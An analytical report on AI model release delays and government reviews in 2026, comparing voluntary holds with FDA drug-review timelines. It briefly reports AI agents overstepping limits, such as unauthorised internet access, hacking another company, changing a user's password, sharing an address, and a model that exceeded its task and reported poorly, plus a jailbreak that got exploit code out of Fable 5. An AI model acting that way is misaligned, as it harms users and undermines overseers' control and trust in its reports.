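Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects large benefits from the technology, and believes that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

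*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by waiting six weeks while its competitors carried on. This is a good argument that the delay sets Anthropic back, but it doesn't answer Häggström's question of whether the delay makes AI safe enough.

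OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has also committed to slowing or stopping development when it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system, and cited the summer pause as an example (OpenAI).

### Do the pauses help the companies?

Other critics think the companies benefit from announcing such pauses. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would let established companies with many lawyers shape the law and keep out competitors. He also complains that Amodei gives no plan for controlling the officials who would have power over AI.

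Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, listed its shares on 19 November and announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. The delay affected a model that had not begun its main training and did not hold back the products Anthropic could sell that quarter. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. But MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

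Amodei had answered the charge of favouring large companies in August. He said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or small training budgets (Fortune (2026)). Such exemptions protect a small company only until it tries to build a frontier model. It would then face the same tests and waiting periods as Anthropic, with much less money to pay for them. This is Tech Trenches' main objection.

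The critics also compare Amodei's public proposals with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. After the draft became public in October, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state rules. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

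## How long do reviews last when a government or a law sets them?

Developers decided when to end the holds described so far, but in June 2026 the US government twice took over that decision. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected customers, which delayed the public release by 13 days. Longer waits have been set out in writing, but none has yet been applied, and the best-known state laws on advanced AI don't require any wait.

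### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees.

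Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, so a company that had already verified its customers' nationality might have kept serving many of them.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explains that these letters take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. Few officials need to agree to them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a congressional hearing in July that no other agency had reviewed the Fable order or needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments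 would have had a say in an ordinary licence application (S&P Global (2026)).

Lawyers disagree about whether the export rules allow these restrictions. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses more doubt. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet he restricted foreigners of almost every nationality. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

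For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether Anthropic "releases" its technology by letting them use it. Someone who chats with Fable 5 gets answers but never sees the model's weights, and BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train an imitation, which AI developers call distillation. But the export rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a release of this kind, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. One company sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court had very little time to rule while they were in force.

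### What the government examined, and what ended the suspension

The government was worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. It got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested whether eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code, and all of them could.

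If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But almost all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the flaw look small. Lutnick didn't specify the security concern in his letter, and at first the government described its evidence only verbally. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

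Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless coding work than the old one did. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) quotes his letter to Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who reportedly led the negotiations. Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risks that they would reach people who aren't supposed to have them. In public, he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

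None of these statements gives a score the classifier had to reach. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less for fixing a problem than for giving the government something to cite when it changed its mind.

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, 14 days after the order, the government let a group of US organisations use it again. The government could apparently approve a list of known American users sooner than it could approve a filter meant to work on everybody.

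The 18 days covered negotiations, a review of Amazon's report, and the training and testing of the classifier. Anthropic hasn't said how long each took. US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers had already spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The 18 days therefore cover only the government's second look at the model, and the length of its first look isn't public.

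### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

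OpenAI received a request rather than an order, so it had no statute to challenge. But it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best model off the market with one letter, and could reasonably expect similar treatment if it refused. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview and said it planned to make the models generally available in the coming weeks.

The preview began on 26 June, according to The Next Web (2026). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that it included about 20 vetted partners. CAISI evaluated the model. The model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity had attracted the government's attention (Quartz, 2026), and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions immediately.

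On 7 July, Axios reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch after the extra tests and meetings. Reuters could not verify the report (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. As with Fable 5, nobody has published the test results or said what would have counted as a failure.

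The 13 days are a fairly good measure of delay, because OpenAI said it was putting off a full public launch at the government's request. Without the request, it would presumably have launched around 26 June. The request may have caused slightly less than 13 days of delay if OpenAI needed some of that time to prepare servers, and the company also used the preview to continue its own tests. OpenAI had shown officials the models' capabilities before the preview started, so the government's review lasted longer than the delay.

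OpenAI held back three models in those two weeks, of which Sol was the strongest. Terra was meant to perform about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, and Luna was cheaper still, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. If Terra was only about as capable as a model people could already buy, holding it back can't have prevented much harm unless its safeguards were worse. The delay mainly kept customers from getting the lower price.

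### The White House framework

GPT-5.6 was an early test of a framework that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. The order directs federal agencies to establish a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. S&P Global reports that developers could give the government access "up to 30 days" in advance and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. Engadget instead describes the 30 days as the notice that the order asks companies to give.

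Neither version has to delay a launch by 30 days. A company planning a 1 September release can hand over a nearly finished model on 2 August and keep working on it. It loses time only if officials are still testing on the launch date or insist on seeing the final model. According to Quartz, the government went further than the framework with GPT-5.6 by deciding which customers got access during the review.

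Anthropic has promised to take part. It offered government testers early access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, access to that model's safeguards, and help from its staff. OpenAI took part with GPT-5.6 but made clear that it disliked doing so. It's unclear which other developers have joined.

A developer that declines a voluntary review may face a compulsory one. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

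Someone sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see how the framework works. The White House cyber office withheld all 30 records it found, totaling 60 pages, partly on national security grounds (Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). Outsiders therefore can't use those records to find out when the 30 days begin, which tests the agencies run, or, most important to a developer planning a launch, whether officials can ask for more time.

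### What the laws require in days

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not make developers wait before releasing a model. Their deadlines are for reports, and The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both laws as transparency measures.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it or at the same time. If a critical safety incident occurs, the developer has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

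These laws don't set a minimum length for reviews, but their publication rules could add days to a launch if a developer leaves the report until the end. Large developers already publish long system cards with their models, however, and a company can write most of one during testing.

The European Union comes closer to setting a length. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. Those four weeks are longer than either American review took, but they are meant as time for evaluators to work rather than a wait before release, so a developer that gives evaluators access during post-training may lose no time. The 20 days are also more of a guideline than a strict minimum, and outside testers have often had a week or less under voluntary agreements.

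### Sixty to ninety days

Dario Amodei has proposed the longest specific wait of any leading developer. His November 2026 essay lists five elements he thinks a law on frontier AI needs: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He gives a number of days only for the speed limit.

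Under a rule Amodei proposes, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running away (Freedom Bunker). Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself.

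Like the 14-day rule, this wait would not delay the new model's public release, so the invisible graveyard argument applies only indirectly. Patients and businesses would get that model on time but later models somewhat late.

How far a review sets back Anthropic's research depends on how much the new model would speed that research up. If the model would make researchers twice as fast, waiting 60 to 90 days to use it would set them back 30 to 45 days. If it would make them only 10% faster, the same wait would set them back about five to eight days.

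The rule would also need to define "much more capable". Otherwise a developer could avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, a problem similar to one OpenAI faced when it compared each size of GPT-2 only with the previous one. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the wait.

Amodei's other proposals could cause longer delays, but he doesn't say how long. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that didn't meet safety requirements (Business Today). Under the fifth element, they could also block a model whose abilities had passed a certain threshold without a matching improvement in safety. The essay proposes no values for these thresholds (Diario TI). A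 blocked developer would have to wait until its safety work caught up, which could take a week or several years.

Anthropic had published a more detailed framework earlier in 2026. It would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would have 15 days to report a serious security incident and would publish a risk report at least every six months. An agency could block or withdraw dangerous models, but The Decoder's account of the framework gives no deadline for the agency's decision.

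### The fear of reviews without an end

Both companies objected to the way the government had reviewed their models, though neither rejected government testing altogether. OpenAI wrote that a process like the one for GPT-5.6 should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Anthropic said that recalling a model whenever someone finds a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt every new launch by a frontier developer, since nobody can yet build safeguards that stop all jailbreaks. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law.

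Members of Congress had similar complaints. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised the use of private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for all of them. Kessler expected more rules on releases, but he told a Republican who had questioned the agency's policies that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

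Other critics worry about competitors who face no review. Some argued that the Fable 5 suspension gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, NDTV Profit reports. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if American companies made no progress in the meantime. Under his proposal they could still make progress, since researchers could keep using the older model, but an agency that kept extending the wait could still shorten the lead a lot.

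Brivael Le Pogam's objection that nobody would control the regulators is strongest here. Tabarrok's argument that FDA officials lean towards delay gives a reason to expect extensions. Much then depends on what happens if officials fail to decide. Under the export order, Anthropic had to stay offline until the Commerce Department acted. A law could instead let a developer go ahead when the review period ended, unless the agency had given reasons for extending it. Amodei's wait seems closer to this second approach, but Diario TI's account mentions no limit on how often or for how long an agency could extend it.

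The two American reviews each ended in under three weeks, even though no known deadline forced the government to finish. This is evidence against the idea that officials always prefer delay. But hundreds of millions of people had just lost access to Fable 5, and few regulators face that kind of pressure for every product.

An agreed standard for what a model has to pass would also make an endless review less likely. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because even Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit. But the companies whose models would be assessed are helping to design the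 standard, and the government hasn't said that it will use it.

The last column of this table shows whether a model has actually waited that long or whether the length exists only on paper.

| Review or rule | Length | What has to wait | Served or on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 | 18 days | All use, three days after launch | Served, June 2026 |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 | 14 days for the first approved US organisations | Use by trusted partners | Served, June 2026 |
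| Staggered release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Public release | Served, June to July 2026 |
| White House framework | Up to 30 days of government access | Nothing, if officials finish before the launch date | On paper, and voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No wait; 15 days or 24 hours to report an incident | Nothing | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No wait; 72 hours to report an incident | Nothing | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
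| EU code of practice | 20 business days for most evaluations | Nothing, if testing overlaps with other work | On paper; testers have often had less |
| Amodei's speed limit | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Use of a much more capable model to build its successors | On paper, a proposal |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | No set length | Training or release of a model whose safety lags behind its abilities | On paper, a proposal |

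## Can the length of a voluntary hold predict the delay from a mandate?

The holds lasted anywhere from 11 days to almost two years, and testing alone rarely decided how long.

| Hold | Length | Stated reason | What ended it | What mainly set the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Nearly 9 months | Fake news, spam, impersonation | OpenAI finished its staged release and saw no strong evidence of misuse | Outside conditions |
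| GPT-3 waiting list, 2020–21 | 17 months | Misuse | Better-behaved models and a content filter | Safeguards, perhaps also servers |
| DALL-E 2 waiting list, 2022 | Nearly 6 months | Prohibited images | Stronger filters | Safeguards |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | About 6 months, by Amodei's account | Fear of a race | ChatGPT's launch | Rivalry |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | 0 to 6 months | Making the model safer, avoiding a race | OpenAI finished testing and retraining | Testing and safeguards, mixed with product work |
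| Voice Engine's cloning, from 2024 | 21 months to wider access | Impersonation | Consent checks for approved customers, a partial end | Outside conditions |
| Sora, 2024 | Under 10 months | Misinformation, deepfakes | Filters and limits on videos of people | Safeguards and computing costs |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | About 3 weeks | More safety tests | Tests found little added risk | Testing |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | 9 to 15 weeks | Hacking ability | Filters that block hacking | Safeguards |
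| OpenAI's summer training pause, 2026 | 2 weeks, or up to 5½ for the largest run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | At most 45 days | Hacking ability | Safeguards that OpenAI judged good enough | Safeguards |
| OpenAI's September training pause, 2026 | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access | Security repairs | Safeguards |
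| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Never released; successor 17 to 47 days after the planned date | Exceeding its task, poor reporting | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead | Poor test results |
| Anthropic's summer training pause, 2026 | Several weeks | Claude's unauthorised actions | Security improvements | Safeguards |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining, 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Alignment and security | Still in force at the announcement | Safeguards |
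| Anthropic's pause on some releases, 2026 | Not known | Weak misuse filters | Still in force at the announcement | Safeguards |
| Meta's Muse agent, 2026 | "Several months" | More safety tests | Disputed | Testing or rivalry |

### How much would a review add?

The delay from a mandate depends on how much of the government's review would overlap with work the developer was doing anyway. Suppose a review takes R days and starts when the main training run ends, after Q days in a queue. Without the review, the developer would have taken G days to get from the end of training to release. The added delay is then:

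max(0, R + Q − G)

The "max" keeps the added delay from falling below zero, because a review that finishes early doesn't bring the release forward. If the review can start only on the finished model, it doesn't overlap with the developer's work, so the added delay is R + Q.

A 90-day review is a realistic example because an earlier version of the White House's executive order gave the government up to 90 days with an advanced model, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The table applies a 90-day review to a gap of seven months (about 213 days), as with GPT-4, and to a gap of six weeks.

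| Type of review | Added delay with a 7-month gap | Added delay with a 6-week gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, starting when training ends | None | 48 days |
| The same, after a 30-day queue | None | 78 days |
| 90 days, on the finished model only | 90 days | 90 days |
| The same, after a 30-day queue | 120 days | 120 days |

A long gap between training and release therefore shortens the delay a mandate adds, at least if the review can start early. In that case, opponents of mandates are wrong to cite GPT-4's seven months as a forecast of the delay, because the gap would have covered the review and the queue with about three months left over. The same rule could add more delay for developers that release models sooner after training.

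The final executive order cut the 90 days to 30. Many AI companies had wanted a shorter period because models develop quickly, according to CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. A 30-day review fits within a six-week gap and adds no delay, but a 30-day queue before it would add 18 days. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, and that the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. If officials also wanted partners to try the model before the public did, as with GPT-5.6, R would have to include that time.

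The formula assumes that the model passes. Suppose the reviewers find a fault on the last day that takes nine weeks to fix, about as long as Anthropic spent on filters after announcing Mythos Preview. Even if nobody repeated the tests, a developer with a six-week gap would release 111 days late instead of 48, while one with a seven-month gap would finish the repair on day 153 and still release on time.

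A rule could also combine an early review with a short check of the finished model. A seven-day check would add a week to each developer's delay, for a total of 7 days for the slower one and 55 for the faster one. The check is much shorter than a second 90-day review, but it works only if the finished model is similar enough to the version the reviewers examined.

A developer may avoid the queue by booking a place before training ends. But a rule can also cause delay before the period the formula measures. Amodei's proposals include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. An assessment that took longer than the preparations for training would postpone training.

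### Models are late for other reasons too

Developers also delay models for poor performance. Meta finished pretraining a model code-named Avocado at the end of 2025 and aimed to release it in mid-March 2026, but then moved the release to at least May, according to The Indian Express' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns*. In Meta's internal tests, Avocado had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 but not the newer Gemini 3.0, and Meta's AI leaders discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for the company's products.

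Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* reports that Meta released a model called Muse Spark in April. This was probably Avocado, in which case it came out two to six weeks after the original target.

Suppose a 90-day review of Avocado had begun on 31 December. It would have ended on 31 March, 16 days after Meta's target launch date but before the actual launch. The review would have caused no delay, because Meta wasn't ready, but measuring against the plan would give a delay of 16 days. G therefore has to be the gap that would really have occurred, including ordinary slippage. Comparing a planned date with an actual one risks blaming a review for delay that a weak model would have caused anyway.

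Even this delay may not have been entirely due to performance. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse Spark had "triggered some high-risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. Meta responded by keeping the model's weights private, which didn't necessarily delay the release.

A shortage of computing power can also delay a launch, as it may have with GPT-4 and Sora. One delay at Meta doesn't show how late models usually are. Estimating that would require planned and actual dates for ordinary releases at Google, xAI and other developers, excluding any delayed partly for safety.

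### Why holds may overstate the delay

Developers had reasons to wait that wouldn't apply to a regulator testing for particular dangers. OpenAI held back GPT-2 partly to set an example, and Anthropic held back the first Claude to avoid starting a race.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* on thezvi, draws a related distinction between OpenAI, which delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution because it didn't know what it had, and Anthropic, which was worried about a specific ability to break into software. Romero (2026) makes much the same comparison in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, though he still isn't sure whether the GPT-2 hold was a marketing gimmick and leans towards genuine worry. A test for a specific danger can at least produce a result, whereas a company worried about the unknown can always find a reason to wait another month. A law built on such tests therefore needn't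 cause a delay as long as GPT-2's nine months.

A wish to look responsible may also have affected some holds. In September 2026, Fortune described two leading companies as apparently competing to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model. The wish to appear safer could lengthen a pause and the fear of losing customers could shorten it, so the overall effect isn't clear.

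Some people in the industry thought the summer pauses resulted directly from the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. But the incidents with rogue agents that prompted the letter also gave the companies a reason to pause, even without it.

Much of the work that a law would require already happens before release. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that the major developers already test their models and that it would be insane not to, and he now thinks the same of third-party testing. If a regulator accepted those results, it would only need time to check them. Adding the full length of a voluntary hold to the developer's existing schedule would count the same work twice.

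However, Mowshowitz doubts that the existing tests have "teeth". A test with teeth, meaning one that can stop a launch, might take no longer than a voluntary test if the model passes, but much longer if the model fails and the developer can't choose to accept the risk.

A developer can also extend a hold because nobody has set it a deadline. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to release Mythos-level models in the coming weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Twelve days later, it released Fable 5, but no rule would have stopped it from taking another month. A law could require officials to decide by a fixed date.

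The publicly known holds are also an unrepresentative sample. A company that tests a model for a week, finds nothing and launches on time has no hold to announce. The table at the start of this section includes the cases that made news because something went wrong or the wait was long. Averaging them would exaggerate how long testing delays a typical model.

### Why holds may understate it

A developer's own testers can start on a new model as soon as they are free, but developers that share a regulator may have to wait while it reviews other companies' models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, counts 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, or about 47 a year. If each release needed a 90-day review, the regulator would have about 12 reviews under way at any time.

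An agency with enough staff for only eight reviews at once would finish about 32 a year and fall behind by about 14. After a year, a developer joining the queue would wait more than five months for its review to begin. A modest shortage of staff can therefore soon cause a longer delay than the review itself. These figures aren't a forecast, because a law that covered only the most capable models would involve far fewer reviews.

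If officials get more blame for harm than for delay, as in the "invisible graveyard" argument, they may also take longer to approve a model than its developer would. The developer loses sales every week it waits, so it has a reason to finish testing.

Competition also limits how long companies can wait voluntarily. The signatories of the open letter acknowledged that no developer could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, Tech Trenches reports. A company may therefore end a hold because of competition, whether or not the safety work is complete. A mandate that made all competitors wait would weaken that pressure,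 though foreign developers might still be free to continue.

Competition may have cut short Meta's hold on the release of Muse, but accounts conflict. Muse is an agent that operates apps and other software for its users, not the Muse Spark model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had postponed Muse's launch by several months for further safety tests and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

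The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* gives a different account of how the delay ended. Instinct, a 14-person start-up, had built a similar agent that was becoming popular. According to three unnamed people with knowledge of an August meeting, Zuckerberg feared losing Meta's competitive edge and said Muse was ready to release despite the risks. Two of them said the executives he met knew of safety concerns from recent tests, including a case in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission.

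Meta launched Muse on 8 September. A spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had prompted the launch and repeated that the company had delayed Muse for several months "to make sure we got this right".

The two accounts are partly compatible, since Meta may have started the hold for safety and ended it because of Instinct. Meta did have safety problems to work on that summer. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, news came out on 5 August that Meta's Muse AI had hacked another company after a mistake in a cybersecurity test gave it internet access. The accounts still conflict over whether Meta had finished its safety work by September.

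Instinct's success would not have given a regulator a reason to hurry, and the regulator might have held Muse back until Meta fixed the password problem. It is debatable whether that would have been better. The Indian Express reports only a few safety problems since the launch, such as Muse giving a user's address to a seller without permission. By then 1.8 million people were using the agent every day, and a longer review would have made them wait.

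Voluntary holds also come mostly from developers that expect they can fix whatever they find. OpenAI and Anthropic had testers, filters and monitoring to build on. A mandate would also apply to developers such as xAI, which has released a model without commissioning outside tests. A developer that had to build its safeguards from scratch could wait much longer than Anthropic did with Mythos. The length of OpenAI's and Anthropic's holds is therefore weak evidence of how long a mandate would delay the companies it would affect most.

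### What happened with drugs

We can test these worries against the history of US drug approval, which includes decades of mandatory reviews. Reviews were very slow at first. Olson (2002) puts the average between 1980 and 1992 at about two and a half years.

Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies began paying a fee with each application, and the FDA used the money to review drugs faster. In return, the agency accepted target times for its reviews. The targets are ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one, according to Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group.

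Estimates of the change come from the FDA, Friends of Cancer Research, the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*, and *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026) by the industry group BIO.

| Source | Measure | Before the law took effect | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Average approval time | 31.3 months (1985–92) | 20.8 months (1993–96) |
| FDA | Median approval time | 22 months (1992) | Under 12 months (1999) |
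| Friends of Cancer Research | Average review time | 27 months (1992) | 13.3 months (2012) |
| BIO | Median review time | 29 months | Under 1 year |

Every source shows a large fall, but the starting figures differ because some sources use averages and others medians, and they don't all count the same drugs. The FDA also separates the time it spends reviewing an application from the total time from application to approval, which includes any time the company takes to answer questions.

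BIO says that before 1992 the FDA didn't have enough staff for its growing workload. Once companies started paying for more capacity, average approval times fell by about a third within a few years. This suggests that an AI regulator with too few testers could also have long queues, and that having developers pay for more testers could shorten them.

It is harder to tell how much of the earlier delay came from officials' fear of blame. If fear had been the only cause, hiring more reviewers would have done little. But the law also set target times, which made delays easier to see and gave officials a reason to avoid them. The figures can't separate the effect of the extra staff from that of the targets.

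Olson writes that complaints about FDA delays from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led to the 1992 law. People with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they wanted, so these victims of delay were visible. Users of AI models can complain too, as customers of Fable 5 could when it went offline, but few people can say what they lost because a model they had never used came out late. Even for drugs, complaints did not work quickly, as reviews had been slow for more than a decade before the law changed.

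*Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee ERA* (2000) found that the total time from the start of a drug's development to its arrival on the market "had not changed appreciably", even though reviews had become faster. The work before the application had evidently grown longer, offsetting the time saved. An AI law could have a similar weakness if it limited reviews to 90 days but let officials demand months of trials first.

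The FDA's review targets could cause long delays if applied to AI models. If a ten-month review could start when training ended, a developer that normally takes seven months from the end of training to release would be about three months late, and one that takes six weeks would be about eight and a half months late. A six-month priority review would not delay the slower developer, but would delay the faster one by about four and a half months. If reviewers would accept only the finished model, both developers would wait the full six or ten months.

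The targets aren't upper limits either. The average in 2012 was still more than 13 months, although a target applies to one round of review and some drugs need several. The US reviews of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 took under three weeks, but both were urgent, and two cases are unlikely to create a queue.

### The same models in Europe

Comparing countries avoids one problem with voluntary holds, because if a developer releases a model in the United States and later in Europe, the American date shows roughly when the model was ready. GovAI used this method on the 375 releases it studied and found that developers delayed or withheld 11% in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26).

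Most models therefore reached European users no later than American users, despite the EU's stricter rules. A company may also launch late in a country because of translation, staffing or a lack of servers, so the 11% doesn't measure the effect of regulation. GovAI assessed the most likely reason for each delay from public sources, but a company may not state its real reason, and may prefer to blame a regulator when its product wasn't ready.

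This method also misses rules that delay a model everywhere. If a developer waited for European approval before launching anywhere, the gap between the two dates would be zero, even though the rule had delayed both launches. The EU also didn't require these models to pass a 90-day review, so the figures can't show how long one would take. They are more useful as evidence that strict rules don't always lead to late releases.

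### How people use the holds in arguments

Zuckerberg cited Muse's delay as evidence that companies can pace themselves. In the September post that ETV Bharat reports, he wrote that every developer has "the responsibility and incentive" to move only as fast as it can train its models safely. He expected companies that didn't to face legal liability and lose users' trust. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, similarly argued that market pressure would hold companies accountable and that there was less need for new AI regulation or a slowdown.

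If the unnamed sources are right about Muse, Zuckerberg's example weakens his argument, because market pressure ended the delay while executives still had safety concerns.

In his November essay, Amodei presents the voluntary measures of his company, Anthropic, as first steps towards the framework that he wants Congress to make compulsory. The measures show that one rich company can bear some delay, but not that a smaller one could, or that a government would finish its reviews as quickly. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, answered the essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams.

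Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that a coordinated slowdown fails if one participant refuses to comply, and describes Zuckerberg as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI development to go faster. This argument could support either a mandate, which would bind Meta too, or the view that slowing down is unrealistic.

Tech Trenches contrasts how Anthropic's two delays were treated. The four-month delay with Mythos got a defensive post on X, months later, while the six-week pretraining delay got a legislative programme and a round of news coverage. The attention a delay gets in the debate may have little to do with its length.

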